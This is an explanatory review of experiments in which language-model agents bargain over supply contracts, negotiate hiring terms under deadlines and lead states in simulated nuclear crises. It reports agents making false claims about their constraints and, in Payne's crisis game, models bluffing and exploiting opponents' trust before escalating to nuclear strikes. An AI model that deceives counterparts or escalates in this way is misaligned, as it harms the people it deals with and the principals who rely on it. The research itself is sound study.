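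Earlier laboratory tests mostly contradicted the Coase conjecture, as opening prices rose when players were more patient. A concern for fairness may explain this, since people often reject offers that give them much less than their opponent. Fanning and Kloosterman studied bargaining with a single obvious fair division, where one person made all the offers and there was no deadline. Most pairs came close to an immediate even split. Divisions were relatively unequal in a one-shot game, where the responder could not wait for a better offer.

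Bargainers in both the laboratory and the field also compromise much more than a war of attrition allows. In Abreu and Gul's model, a party holds its demand until one side gives way completely, but in Roth and Malouf's experiment, small changes in demand did not lead to immediate agreement. Wolitzky reports the same mismatch in union contracts, where one side rarely concedes everything, and in online sales, where bargainers often split the difference or walk away for good.

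## Language models bargaining over supply contracts

Companies have begun to hand bargaining over to software. Walmart, for example, uses agents from Pactum to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, found that two language models usually don't settle quickly, even though a model can work through the algebra of alternating offers in seconds. The researchers ran 9,840 negotiations among nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, and compared the results with a computed equilibrium.

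### The game and its equilibrium

A seller can make a product for 30 dollars a unit, and a buyer can resell it for 60. They have to agree on a quantity and a total payment. The buyer knows whether demand will be high, averaging 80 units, or low, averaging 40, while the seller knows only that the two are equally likely. An unsold unit loses 30 dollars and a missed sale forgoes 30 dollars of profit, so the best order equals the average demand. The surplus, meaning the two sides' combined expected profit, is then about 2,161 dollars if demand is high and 961 if it is low.

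The two sides take turns making offers, one per round for at most ten rounds, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. Liang and Xu put these rules in the prompt. They told each agent the payoff formulas and both sides' discount factors, but told only the buyer the true demand. They instructed the agents to refuse any contract that would lose them money, and left them to work out what to offer and how to interpret the other side's behaviour.

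The prompt also contained a hint that the proposer gets a larger share than the responder. This is true in Rubinstein's model when the parties are equally patient, but a buyer with a discount factor of 0.4 facing a seller with a discount factor of 0.9 gets only 16% even when it proposes. An agent that took the hint literally would have a reason to refuse a good offer and make the next offer itself, so the prompt may have caused some of the delay.

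The equilibrium has to account for a buyer that might pretend demand is low. Suppose both discount factors are 0.9 and the buyer makes the first offer. An honest high-demand buyer gets 53% of the larger surplus, or 1,137 dollars. If it pretends demand is low, it gets 53% of the smaller surplus, or 506 dollars, plus 239 dollars because it is almost certain to sell all 40 units. The total is 745 dollars, so the buyer does better by being honest.

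If the buyer's factor is 0.4, a high-demand buyer earns 338 dollars by being honest and 389 by posing as a low-demand buyer. A real low-demand buyer must then order about 38 units instead of 40 to prove that its demand is low. The smaller order costs it less than 4 dollars but would cost an impostor about 50, enough to remove the incentive to pose. The buyer can therefore prove its type in the first round, whereas the low-value buyer in the earlier bicycle example could do so only by waiting.

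When the seller opens, a high-demand buyer accepts the first offer, while a low-demand buyer rejects it and makes a counteroffer that the seller accepts in the second round. Negotiations that the seller opens therefore take 1.5 rounds on average, and those that the buyer opens take one round, so the overall benchmark is 1.25 rounds.

Liang and Xu took the seller-first equilibrium from Feng, Lai and Lu (2015) and derived the buyer-first one themselves. They proved that it exists, but not that it is the only one. Their formulas use Rubinstein's shares for bargaining with no limit on rounds, although these negotiations stopped after ten. With both discount factors at 0.9 and demand known to both sides, the ten-round limit would cut the first proposer's share from 53% to 34%, because the other side makes the last offer. The effect largely cancels out in the averages, since each side opened half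 of the negotiations.

### How long the agents took

The main results come from 2,160 negotiations in which each model bargained with a copy of itself. The agents reached agreement in 98.9% of them and created 95.4% of the possible surplus before discounting. They took 2.98 rounds on average, more than twice the benchmark. Discounting for the time they took removed between 21% and 34% of the possible surplus, depending on the two factors.

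| Buyer's factor | Seller's factor | Average rounds | Surplus lost to discounting | Buyer's share | Buyer's share in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 3.39 | 21% | 52% | 51% |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 3.09 | 32% | 51% | 25% |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 2.63 | 34% | 40% | 13% |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 2.82 | 30% | 71% | 91% |

In equilibrium, bargaining takes 1.25 rounds in all four cases and loses between 2% and 5% of the surplus to discounting. The agents settled less than a round sooner when one side was impatient, which was too little to offset the heavier discounting per round.

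Part of the delay came from poor opening offers. Sellers that moved first proposed 60.5 units on average, about halfway between the efficient quantities for high and low demand. Buyers that moved first made much better offers, about 78 units when demand was high and 42 when it was low, yet those negotiations took just as long. The agents nearly settled the quantity, then spent the remaining rounds haggling over the price, which only moves money from one side to the other.

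### Why stronger models took longer

Liang and Xu sorted the models into three tiers. The flagship models took 3.25 rounds and created 98.9% of the possible surplus before discounting. The middle tier took 2.93 rounds and created 96.4%, and the baseline models took 2.75 rounds and created 91.0%. They attribute this to stronger agents searching for a good contract through repeated proposals and refusals, while weaker ones settle for a rough early offer.

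Most of the weaker models' losses have simpler causes. The baseline tier lost 9 points of surplus, of which about 4 came from wrong quantities, 3 from failed deals and the rest from contracts that lost money for one side. Baseline agents accepted such contracts in 19.2% of their agreements, and flagship agents never did. In one case, a low-demand buyer offered 2,400 dollars for 40 units, believing it would make a small profit, though its expected revenue was only 2,161 dollars. Correct arithmetic would have prevented this mistake without any extra rounds of bargaining.

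The results for individual models don't fit the search explanation well either. Gemini-2.5-Flash created 98.7% of the surplus in 2.45 rounds, while GPT-4o-mini took 3.40 rounds to create 84.6%. When Liang and Xu had GPT-5.2 do more reasoning before each move, its negotiations shortened from 2.95 rounds to 2.53, and the surplus before discounting hardly changed. So at least some of the delay seems to come from too little reasoning about each offer. After discounting, the surplus was about 65% for both the flagship and baseline tiers.

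Stronger models may also take longer because they hold out for a better price. With GPT-5.2 as the buyer, replacing a GPT-5-mini seller with GPT-5.2 lengthened the average negotiation from 2.03 rounds to 2.68 and raised the seller's profit from $680 to $926. Liang and Xu attribute GPT-5.2's success as a seller to its willingness to delay. But with GPT-5-mini as the buyer, the same replacement raised the seller's profit from $777 to $931, while negotiations barely lengthened, from 2.43 rounds to 2.46. Holding out can therefore explain only part of the stronger seller's higher profit.

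Negotiation times differ more when the models come from different companies. When Gemini-3-Pro sold to Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, the average negotiation took 4.70 rounds and the seller made $587. When Qwen3-Max sold to Gemini-3-Pro, it took 2.35 rounds and the seller made $315. At a discount factor of 0.9 per round, the company Gemini represents would lose about 22% of its profit to the extra wait, but the slower seller would still earn more. At 0.7, the loss would be 57%, and the faster seller would earn more.

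### Patience as a setting

In Rubinstein's model, one discount factor determines both how a party bargains and how much it loses from delay. Liang and Xu point out that delegating to an agent separates the two. Economic patience reflects the principal's actual losses from delay, which rewriting a prompt can't change. Strategic patience is the discount factor in the agent's prompt. The principal can set it to any value, so a company that needs parts by Friday can have its agent bargain as if it could wait all year.

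The agents' announced patience affected how they split the surplus. The buyer's share rose from 40% when the buyer was much less patient than the seller to 71% when it was much more patient. However, their splits were far closer to even than in equilibrium, and a moderate gap in patience had no visible effect. Lowering the buyer's discount factor from 0.9 to 0.7 would halve its share in equilibrium, but the share stayed at about 51%.

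In Liang and Xu's study, patience accounted for about 14% of the total variation in the buyer's share of the surplus. They report 90%, but that is patience's share of the variation explained by the four factors in their calculation (patience, model tier, level of demand and who proposed first), which together explained only 15% of the total. The calculation left out which company made the model, though this clearly mattered. When models bargained with copies of themselves, buyers got on average 40% of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's.

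Liang and Xu tested which setting served a principal best by keeping one side's discount factor at 0.9 and setting the other's to 0.9, 0.7 or 0.4. They valued each outcome at the principal's economic patience. When that patience was 0.9, all nine models did best as sellers when prompted with 0.9. When it was 0.7, seven of the nine still did best with 0.9. Since 0.9 was the highest setting available, both results fit the rule that a seller should appear as patient as possible.

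This rule did not hold for buyers. With an economic patience of 0.9, only four of the nine models did best as buyers with a matching prompt. The other five did better with a lower setting, which gained GPT-4o-mini 278 dollars. One reason may be that, on the averages in the table, a buyer with a factor of 0.7 got the same share as one with 0.9, a little sooner. With an economic patience of 0.7, four models did best with a matching prompt, three with a higher setting and two with a lower one.

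These gains are probably somewhat overestimated. In each condition, Liang and Xu picked the best of three averages, each from only 15 negotiations, and a setting tends to come out best partly by luck. Their statistical tests do confirm that the setting matters.

They also ran 540 negotiations with every mention of discounting and time pressure removed from the prompts. Compared with negotiations where both factors were 0.9, the average length rose from 3.39 to 4.02 rounds, and the share of first offers accepted fell from 8.5% to 4.3%. The surplus created stayed at about 95%. OpenAI's models still favoured sellers and Alibaba's still favoured buyers.

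In theory, an agent that loses nothing by waiting and will make the tenth and final offer should hold out for nearly everything. The agents typically settled around the fourth round instead. This suggests that they follow a customary pattern of haggling, which talk of discounting speeds up slightly, rather than calculate what they could gain by waiting.

### What a round costs

A round in these experiments takes seconds. If it takes ten, a discount factor of 0.9 means that a contract loses half its value in just over a minute, which no ordinary supply contract does. The rounds beyond the benchmark would add about 17 seconds. At an interest rate of 10% a year, that delay would cost far less than a cent, even on the larger surplus of 2,161 dollars.

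The loss of 21% to 34% follows from the discount factors Liang and Xu assigned, and they describe it as a stress test of what happens when delay is expensive. The number of rounds is firmer evidence about the agents themselves, as is the 4.6% of surplus the agents failed to create before any discounting.

A factor of 0.9 could be realistic if a person had to approve every offer. If each approval took a week and the goods were for a short selling season, taking three rounds instead of one would be a serious loss. But the company could let the agents bargain freely and review only the final contract, and the extra rounds would again take seconds. How much delay matters therefore depends heavily on where a company puts its human checks.

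A discount factor can also represent the risk that talks collapse between rounds. A factor of 0.9 would then mean a 10% chance of collapse after each refusal. Liang and Xu mention this interpretation but do not test it. In the main experiment, only 24 of the 2,160 negotiations ended without a deal, all after reaching the ten-round limit.

### When both principals choose

Liang and Xu changed one side's patience at a time and left open what happens when both principals choose. Rubinstein's formula gives a first answer. If both prompts set the discount factor to 0.9 and the buyer proposes first, the buyer gets 53% of the surplus. If the seller's principal raises its factor to 0.99, the buyer's share falls to 9%. The buyer's principal can restore an almost even split by also choosing 0.99. Because agreement in Rubinstein's model is immediate, neither principal loses anything to delay, so each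 has a reason to write a higher number regardless of its actual economic patience.

In the model, this race to make agents more patient is harmless, because it ends with the agents agreeing to a nearly even split in the first round. It could be wasteful with actual language models, whose negotiations grew longer as the stated cost of delay fell. An increase from 3.39 to 4.02 rounds would reduce what principals with an economic factor of 0.7 receive by about a fifth. Both principals might then do better with impatient agents, though each would be tempted to make its own more patient. The waste is negligible if a round takes only seconds. The mixed results for buyers also suggest that some principals would drop out of the race early.

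This reasoning assumes that each side knows the factor in the other's prompt. Liang and Xu truthfully told both agents both factors. Lowering the buyer's factor therefore changed both how the buyer bargained and what the seller believed about the buyer, and the experiment can't separate these effects. A principal with urgent needs might want its agent to close quickly but the opponent to believe that the agent can wait for months. Liang and Xu did not test what happens when an agent's factor is hidden from the other side.

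If principals can misstate their patience, an opponent who cannot inspect the prompt has no reason to believe a claimed discount factor of 0.99. The agent then has to show patience through its behaviour. In Abreu and Gul's model, holding out is informative only because delay reduces the bargainer's payoff, and an agent that refuses nine offers in ninety seconds loses almost nothing. Its refusals are therefore poor evidence that its principal can wait until next month. To give better evidence, the agent would have to let real time pass, perhaps by leaving an offer unanswered for a week.

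The agents seldom called an offer final on their own while planning to keep bargaining. Liang and Xu had another language model compare the agents' public messages with their private reasoning, and it flagged this bluff in 0.7% of turns and false claims about other constraints in 9.4%. No person checked the model's labels, so the rates are rough.

### Holding out in other experiments

Training can make a model hold out more. Bergemann and colleagues, whose tournament favoured models that opened high and conceded gradually, also trained two small versions of Alibaba's Qwen3. They first trained them to imitate example negotiations, which roughly doubled the models' share of the surplus but led to fewer deals. Reinforcement learning, in which a model repeats a task and is rewarded for good results, then restored the number of deals but reduced the gain in surplus.

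Bergemann and colleagues attribute the reversal to the reward, which did not distinguish a sensible refusal from a mistaken acceptance. In some of their negotiations, no price could suit both sides, so an agent had to walk away. Their payoff formulas also did not penalize delay, so a late deal was worth as much as an early one, although an agent that held out too long risked losing the deal.

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) reports the same trade-off in a contest between prompts. In the contest, 253 participants wrote instructions for agents that all ran on GPT-4o-mini, and the agents then negotiated with each other about 120,000 times. Agents with warm, friendly prompts reached deals more often but got less from each deal than agents with dominant prompts. In negotiations over several issues, the warm agents earned more overall because fewer of their negotiations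 broke down. A warm prompt may therefore be the better choice when failing to agree would cause large losses and a deal could benefit both sides.

The contest also counted the number of turns to agreement as one of its four performance measures. This gave participants a reason to write prompts that made their agents settle quickly, even though the goods lost no value over time. Vaccaro and colleagues measured warmth and dominance from the wording of the prompts, so their results are only indirect evidence of how long an agent would hold out.

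Instructions had less effect in Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), a week-long market in which agents running on the company's Claude models traded real belongings on behalf of 69 employees. Employees who asked their agents to bargain hard were not significantly more likely to sell their items, and they did not get significantly better prices once Anthropic adjusted for their higher asking prices. The choice of model mattered more. For the same item, the stronger model got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, compared with a median price of $12 across the market.

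An order to bargain hard is vaguer than a discount factor, and the opponents in this market had no reliable way of knowing about it. With 69 people, the experiment could also have missed a modest effect. Anthropic did not report how long the agents took or what they lost by waiting. In one example, the stronger model asked 60 dollars for a lab-grown ruby, and competing buyers bid it up to 65. The weaker model asked 40 for the same ruby and let a buyer talk it down to 35. A seller with several interested buyers has an outside option and can hold out for a better offer at little risk. The agents in Liang and Xu's supply-contract game lacked this reason to hold out because they had nobody else to trade with.

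## Language models negotiating against a clock

Liang and Xu's agents had to agree within ten rounds, which an agent can count by rereading the conversation. Many real deadlines fall at a time of day instead. A language model has no internal clock and can only infer from its text how much time has passed. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) tested how this affects bargaining. Two copies of the same model almost always reached agreement when the limit was a number of turns, but rarely did when it was a number of seconds.

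### The hiring negotiation

One agent plays a personnel manager and the other a job candidate. They have to agree on seven terms: salary, start date, location, holiday, training budget, the date of the first pay review and the start of insurance. Each has a secret table showing how many points every option is worth to it. Their interests conflict directly over salary and location, but both want the largest training budget. They can also trade, because the earliest start date gains the manager 4,000 points and loses the candidate 1,200, while ten days of holiday do the reverse. The best contract is worth 23,800 points to the two sides combined, compared with 9,000 if each takes its outside option of 4,500.

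Each negotiation had a limit of 240, 300 or 360 seconds. The clock counted the time each model took to produce its message, plus a simulated speaking time at 150 words a minute, as if the two were talking on the phone. A 240-second negotiation could therefore hold at most 600 words. GPT-5.1-chat-latest, the OpenAI model that Sehgal and colleagues studied most closely, wrote about 93 words a message, or 37 seconds of speaking time. The prompt gave the speaking rate, so an agent could estimate the elapsed time by counting words.

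In the basic condition, the agents learned the time limit once, from their instructions. In the countdown condition, each message from the opponent also included the number of seconds left. Sehgal and colleagues ran 300 negotiations in each condition, 100 at each of three time limits. Agents reached a deal in 4% of negotiations in the basic condition and 32% in the countdown condition. The rates were 11% and 56% with a 360-second limit, and 0% and 8% with a 240-second limit.

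The countdown hardly changed what the agents proposed. In both conditions, the last offer was worth about 19,500 points to the two sides combined, far more than their outside options. That total would stay the same if points shifted from one side to the other, but Sehgal and colleagues also compared equally generous offers under the same limit and found that the countdown multiplied the odds of acceptance by more than six. An extra 1,000 points for the recipient only doubled the odds, so the countdown had about the same effect as adding 2,600 points to the offer.

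### Losing track of time or holding out

An agent that lets a deadline pass may not have noticed the time, or it may have been holding out for better terms, expecting the other side to give way. The silence at the end looks the same in both cases. Holding out can make sense in this game, because delay carries no penalty until the last second, and people who bargain under a deadline often settle just before it.

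Sehgal and colleagues also replaced the clock with a limit on the number of turns, keeping the points and outside options the same. GPT-5.1-chat-latest reached agreement 98 to 100% of the time. An agent that refused to change its demand, or one that could not bargain, would have failed under the turn limit too, so neither stubbornness nor incompetence can explain the 4% agreement rate under the clock.

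Deliberate waiting and a failure to track time can still combine. An agent might plan to hold out until the last moment and then accept. Under a turn limit it knows when that moment is, but the same plan ends without a deal if the agent faces a clock it cannot read. Deal rates alone cannot rule this out. If agreements under the turn limit clustered in the final turn, that would suggest deliberate waiting, while earlier agreements would suggest a simple failure to track time. Sehgal and colleagues treat the comparison as a diagnostic rather than a clean test, because a turn limit also removes any reason to keep messages short.

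In Abreu and Gul's model, a bargainer looks more stubborn the longer it keeps refusing. That inference fails if the bargainer doesn't know that time is running out, so a counterpart could easily misread such an agent. A person who gives in to a silent agent thirty seconds before the deadline may have mistaken its failure to track time for stubbornness.

### Reminders, time tracking and urgency

A revision of May 2026 covers several other reasons why the agents might miss the deadline. One is that a limit mentioned only at the start has less effect as the conversation grows, but this can explain only a small part of the failures. When Sehgal and colleagues repeated the total limit at every turn, without saying how much remained, the deal rate for GPT-5.1-chat-latest rose from 2% to 7%, compared with 23% with a countdown in the same batch. The rate for GPT-4.1 rose from 40% to 47%, compared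 with 68% with a countdown, and the rate for GPT-5-mini did not improve.

The agents may have been able to track the time but not tried to. In another condition, Sehgal and colleagues told them to estimate the words exchanged so far, divide by 2.5 to get the seconds elapsed, and work out the time remaining before each reply. GPT-5.1-chat-latest rose from 2% to 36%, more than the 24% it reached with a countdown, so this model could carry out the missing step when told to. GPT-4.1 improved from 43% to 56%, still below the 70% it reached with a countdown. GPT-5-mini did slightly worse than with no help.

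Sehgal and colleagues suspected that the simulated speech was affecting the results, so they ran GPT-5-mini again without it. In that run, the instruction cut the model's deal rate at 240 seconds from 98% to 21%. They don't explain the drop, but the extra calculation also takes time, which may be part of the cause.

In one condition, every message from the opponent came with the same line, which said that the deadline was approaching and told the agent to act with urgency. The line gave no numbers and appeared even when most of the time was left. Agents that saw it made more deals than agents with an exact countdown. This result is the hardest to explain by missing information alone. Knowing the time is not enough, since an agent must also turn "40 seconds left" into a decision to accept. But the line may simply make an agent readier to agree at any moment, which would make it a poor instruction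 for a negotiator who has an hour left and could wait for a better offer.

### Models that think too long to bargain

Sehgal and colleagues repeated the main experiment with other models and settings. Some of these models reason at length before they reply, and the researchers varied the amount of reasoning for two of them.

| Model | Deals, limit stated once | Deals with countdown | Messages per negotiation, limit stated once |
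|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 45% | 72% | 5.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, no reasoning | 31% | 32% | 7.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 12% | 27% | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | 4% | 32% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5 | 1% | 3% | 2.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.3% | 3% | 2.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, medium reasoning | 0% | 4% | 3.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, very high reasoning | 0% | 1% | 3.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no reasoning | 0% | 0% | 2.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, with reasoning | 0% | 3% | 1.9 |

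The countdown helped or made no difference in all ten comparisons, but the improvement was statistically significant in only five after correction for multiple testing.

Many of the low deal rates have little to do with a sense of time. GPT-5 wrote about 1,800 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) of private reasoning before each message, and two agents can hardly settle seven terms in two or three messages. Qwen3-8B's deal rate fell from 31% to zero when reasoning was turned on. GPT-5.1 reasoned briefly, but its messages were too long, at 216 words and 86 seconds of speech. GPT-5.1-chat-latest most clearly failed to respond to the deadline, because it had time for almost seven messages and still made few deals without a countdown.

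A second scenario, in which a start-up negotiates eight terms with an animator it is hiring, adds little. With limits of 360 to 480 seconds, GPT-5.1-chat-latest reached a deal in 3% to 5% of negotiations with a countdown and in none without one. At shorter limits, it reached no deals with or without a countdown.

The countdown still helped when Sehgal and colleagues removed the simulated speech from the hiring negotiation and shortened the time limits. At 30 seconds, it raised the deal rate from 1% to 84%. At two minutes and above, nearly every pair agreed with or without the countdown. Agents that bargain in text with a deadline hours away would probably never run into this problem.

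The study has no human baseline, so it is not evidence that people who hear a four-minute limit once would do better. The name GPT-5.1-chat-latest refers to whatever version OpenAI is currently serving, and the deal rate with a countdown fell from 32% in the first batch to 23% and 24% in later ones. More important for applying the results, the agents had no clock to consult, and newer models have replaced the ones in the table.

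### Whether a clock solves the problem

An earlier paper, *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025), concluded that language models without a clock can link the number of tokens they produce to the passage of real time, though how well depends on their reasoning ability. Garikaparthi's results in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) were less encouraging. He asked four models to estimate how many seconds each of 68 tasks would take them, then timed the models. GPT-5's median estimate was six times too high and GPT-4o's almost four times. Two small open models' estimates had no significant relation to the true times. A model has little information for estimating these times, because 200 tokens of code may take 4 seconds on a data-centre chip and 20 on a home computer.

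These errors do not explain the missed deadlines in the hiring game. Even after finishing tasks that had taken 19 seconds, GPT-5 estimated that they had taken 32. An agent with that bias would think the deadline was closer than it was and settle too early. On longer tasks the error could go the other way, as when GPT-4o reported that ten minutes of work had taken 30 seconds. The hiring game's length falls between these two cases, and most of the time counted toward its deadline was speaking time, which the agents could have calculated.

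Giving the agent a clock is an obvious remedy, but models that had one still often missed their deadlines in *Timely Machine* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026). The models solved mathematics and science problems with a time limit and a timer they could call. At the tightest limit, three-quarters of the baseline time, GPT-5.1 finished on time in only 33% to 48% of cases, depending on the set of problems. It used the timer on only 8% of problems in two of the sets and 40% in the third. DeepSeek-V3.2 used the timer every time and was still late on two-thirds of the hardest mathematics problems.

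Ma and colleagues trained a small Qwen model first on examples that met their time limits, then with a reward that dropped to zero for any late answer. After training, it finished on time in 52% to 56% of cases, up from 30% to 48%.

Models that can see the time do not always use it sensibly either. Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, tested whether agents look information up again when it may be out of date. An agent should recheck a share price after a few minutes, for example, but not the radius of the Earth. The researchers asked people whether an agent should repeat a lookup or answer from what it already had, and kept 3,016 cases with a clear preference. Without timestamps on the messages, the agents' choices matched people's about as often as guessing would (50% on this measure). With timestamps, no model exceeded 65%.

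The newest models do better, at least on some tasks. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) gave agents with access to a clock 222 tasks and told them to work on each for a set time, from about a minute to 60 hours. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of its runs, its GPT-5.6 Sol in 39%, and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 in 4%. Running the models in different software made little difference, so the gap between Astra and Fable comes mainly from the models.

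Fable's failures resemble those in the hiring game. When the researchers gave it 75 seconds to answer a chemistry question, it thought for ten minutes before it first checked the clock, started counting time from that point, and answered after fifteen minutes. A counterpart with a four-minute deadline would have received no reply in time and might have mistaken the silence for a hard bargaining tactic.

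Astra's result also may not carry over to negotiation, where the task is to finish before the limit. The instruction was to work for the full period, so an agent could pass by filling time. In 14 of the 158 runs that Ofengenden and Andriushchenko could classify, Astra appeared to finish and then put itself to sleep. On a set of 18 questions for which the researchers published each run, Astra always exceeded the requested time, usually by a few per cent. That is accurate timekeeping for the task it had, but in a negotiation, a signature would be worthless if it came even two seconds after the deadline.

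Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also asked the agents how long their finished runs had taken. The agents' estimates were close when they could see the session record, because it contained many file dates and test running times. When the researchers removed these cues, Sol's typical error grew from 7% to a factor of more than five, and Fable's and Astra's reached a factor of about 2.6. The models had relied on the cues to tell how much time had passed. This supports Sehgal and colleagues' view that time information should be part of an agent's interface design, since a conversation with another bargainer contains few such cues unless someone adds them.

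A clock does not help an agent that spends most of its time thinking. *Late but Valuable* (2026) cites Gaia2, a benchmark with a simulated clock, on which models scored lower in urgent situations when they put more effort into reasoning. Sehgal and colleagues saw the same pattern when they turned on Qwen's reasoning. *The World Won't Wait* (2026) proposes using a slow model's reasoning to improve a fast model's decisions, so that the fast model never has to wait for advice while it plays.

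*Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026) instead trains the reasoning model itself in environments that keep changing while it thinks, such as Frogger, a game of dodging traffic. If the model is still thinking when the game advances, it makes no move that turn. The time pressure increases during training. Training a bargainer this way would be harder, because its silence may be deliberate. Penalizing every late agreement could teach it to keep track of time, but also to concede too easily.

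## Language models in simulated military crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash lead rival states in a simulated nuclear crisis. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. No model ever made a concession. In the hiring negotiation, where time was also measured in turns, GPT-5.1-chat-latest nearly always reached a deal when it could count the turns that remained.

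### Payne's crisis game

The two states loosely resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One has better technology and more nuclear warheads, and the other has a larger army. On each turn, both leaders choose one of 30 actions without seeing the other's choice. The actions form a ladder from complete surrender through sanctions, conventional attacks and limited nuclear strikes to all-out nuclear war. Payne gives each action a number between −95 and 1,000, and the eight actions with negative numbers are concessions. The models see a description of each action in words, but not its number.

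The side that chooses the higher action gains territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of five points ends the game. Both sides lose forces as the fighting intensifies. Nuclear-level actions also carry a 5% to 15% risk of an accident that pushes the action further up the ladder.

Each turn, a model assesses the situation, predicts its opponent's move, and then produces a public signal and a private action. The signal states what the model intends to do, and the action is what it does, so a model can announce sanctions but launch an invasion. Separating the two let Payne measure bluffing and let the models judge each other's honesty, because each could see its opponent's signals and actions from the last five turns.

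An opponent reads a signal only on the following turn, when the announced action has already happened. A signal therefore cannot make the opponent yield on the turn it is sent. It affects play only through reputation and threats about later turns.

GPT-5.2's actions matched its signals 75% of the time, Claude's 72% and Gemini's 50%. Claude kept to its signals in 84% of its low-level actions but exceeded them in 70% of its actions between 200 and 500, which include the first use of nuclear weapons. Payne reads this as a plan to build trust and then exploit it. Some of the pattern comes from sorting by action, since a high action has more room to exceed its signal than a low one. But Claude's private reasoning supports his reading in at least one case. In a passage Payne quotes in his summary of the study, *Shall we play a game?* (2026), Claude described a sudden escalation as exploiting its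 rivals' expectation of restraint.

Payne also counted 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that". Opponents stepped down on the next turn after 27% of them, which he takes as a sign that threats usually fail. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often opponents step down without being threatened. Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games, and no model told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended, although the prompts raised the possibility.

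### What a deadline changed

In nine games, which Payne calls open-ended, the models were told only that play would stop after 40 turns. Each of the other twelve had a deadline between turns 12 and 20, when the side holding more territory would win. The wins below exclude games between copies of the same model.

| Model | Wins, open-ended | Wins, deadline | Average action, open-ended | Average action, deadline |
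|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 187 | 198 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 78 | 200 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 183 | 180 |

Claude's win rate fell from 100% in open-ended games to 33% in games with a deadline, while GPT-5.2's rose from 0% to 75%. The average actions show that mainly GPT-5.2's behavior changed, while Claude remained about as aggressive as before. Claude won all three open-ended games against GPT-5.2 but lost all three with a deadline. Its record against Gemini slipped only from 3–0 to 2–1.

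Without a deadline, a side that is gaining ground can wait. If it gains a quarter of a point per turn, it wins after 20 turns without taking a large risk. If the game stops at turn 12, it leads by only three points, and its opponent knows exactly which turn is the last chance to overturn that lead.

The side that is behind may also prefer to wait while it still has time to recover. Suppose it values a win at 100, a defeat at 0 and a nuclear catastrophe at −300. A nuclear strike would bring victory half the time and catastrophe a tenth of the time, so it is worth 50 − 30, or 20. If holding back leaves a 30% chance of recovering and winning, it is worth 30, which is better than striking. On the last turn there is no chance of recovery, so the strike becomes the better choice. This result depends on the winner taking everything. If the loser could keep the territory it still held, a narrow defeat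 would be worth something and the strike would be less attractive.

GPT-5.2 reasoned similarly in a contest over mineral deposits. It was behind on the final turn and wrote that using nuclear weapons was extremely dangerous but that the alternative was certain defeat. It used a tactical nuclear weapon and won. In another game, Claude led by almost four points on turn 11 of 12. It inferred that GPT-5.2's resolve might be weakening, because GPT-5.2 had not followed through on a nuclear threat. GPT-5.2 then threatened to destroy Claude's cities and won outright.

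Waiting did not help GPT-5.2 in the open-ended games, because it lost territory every turn it was on a lower rung of the escalation ladder than its opponent. Payne found that the model's restraint never improved a losing position.

Payne suggests that GPT-5.2 used its reputation for restraint against its opponents when it had a deadline. In his main example, it held back against Gemini for 18 turns and then launched a nuclear campaign on turn 19, which an accident turned into all-out war. Its signal that turn was honest, but Gemini could not have read it in time. The record would look the same whether GPT-5.2 had planned a trap or had held back out of habit and struck when time ran short, and Payne leaves open which it was. Last-minute gambles can explain only some of the results, since half the deadline games ended more than two turns before the deadline.

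### Few games and different stories

The sample is small, since each model played only twelve games, not counting those against copies of itself. If the deadline made no difference and Claude's eight wins and four losses fell at random, Claude would win all six of its open-ended games about 3% of the time. Under the same assumptions, GPT-5.2 would lose all four of its open-ended games about 3% of the time. The two results are not independent, because Claude and GPT-5.2 played six of the games against each other.

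The scenarios with deadlines also differed in subject from the open-ended ones. The open-ended scenarios mostly concerned wavering allies and shifts in power. Two of the four deadline scenarios involved threats to the state's survival, and in one of those the models were told that success required "decisive nuclear action". Payne concedes that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario, but argues that each model's consistent behavior across scenarios suggests it was responding to time. But a model that responded to higher stakes could also have acted more aggressively in most of the deadline games.

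The contest over minerals is better evidence for Payne's view, because nothing in it threatened the state's survival. GPT-5.2 won both of its deadline games in that scenario and used nuclear weapons in both. Payne also quotes from an open-ended game in the same scenario, where GPT-5.2 was behind on turn 40 but still trying to avoid nuclear use. He adds that GPT-5.2 de-escalated in early rounds of the scenario about an imminent nuclear attack, before he enforced the deadline. These comparisons keep the scenario roughly constant and suggest that the deadline had a real effect, but they rest on a handful of games.

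### Why no model conceded

No model chose any of the eight concessions in any game. The mildest action any of them took, returning forces to their pre-crisis positions, made up 6.9% of choices. Payne suggests that training may make escalation easier to learn than surrender, or that the models may treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

The rules provide another explanation, because a player who cared only about winning would never concede under them. In a war of attrition, a player who concedes avoids the losses that further waiting would bring. In Payne's game, a concession may slow the loss of forces, but territory alone decides the winner, and a concession loses more territory than a return to the starting positions. If the opponent chooses an action numbered 80, a return to the starting positions leaves a gap of 80 between the two actions, and a withdrawal numbered −38 leaves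 a gap of 118. In several scenarios, the instructions also included warnings that backing down would bring defections or new challenges.

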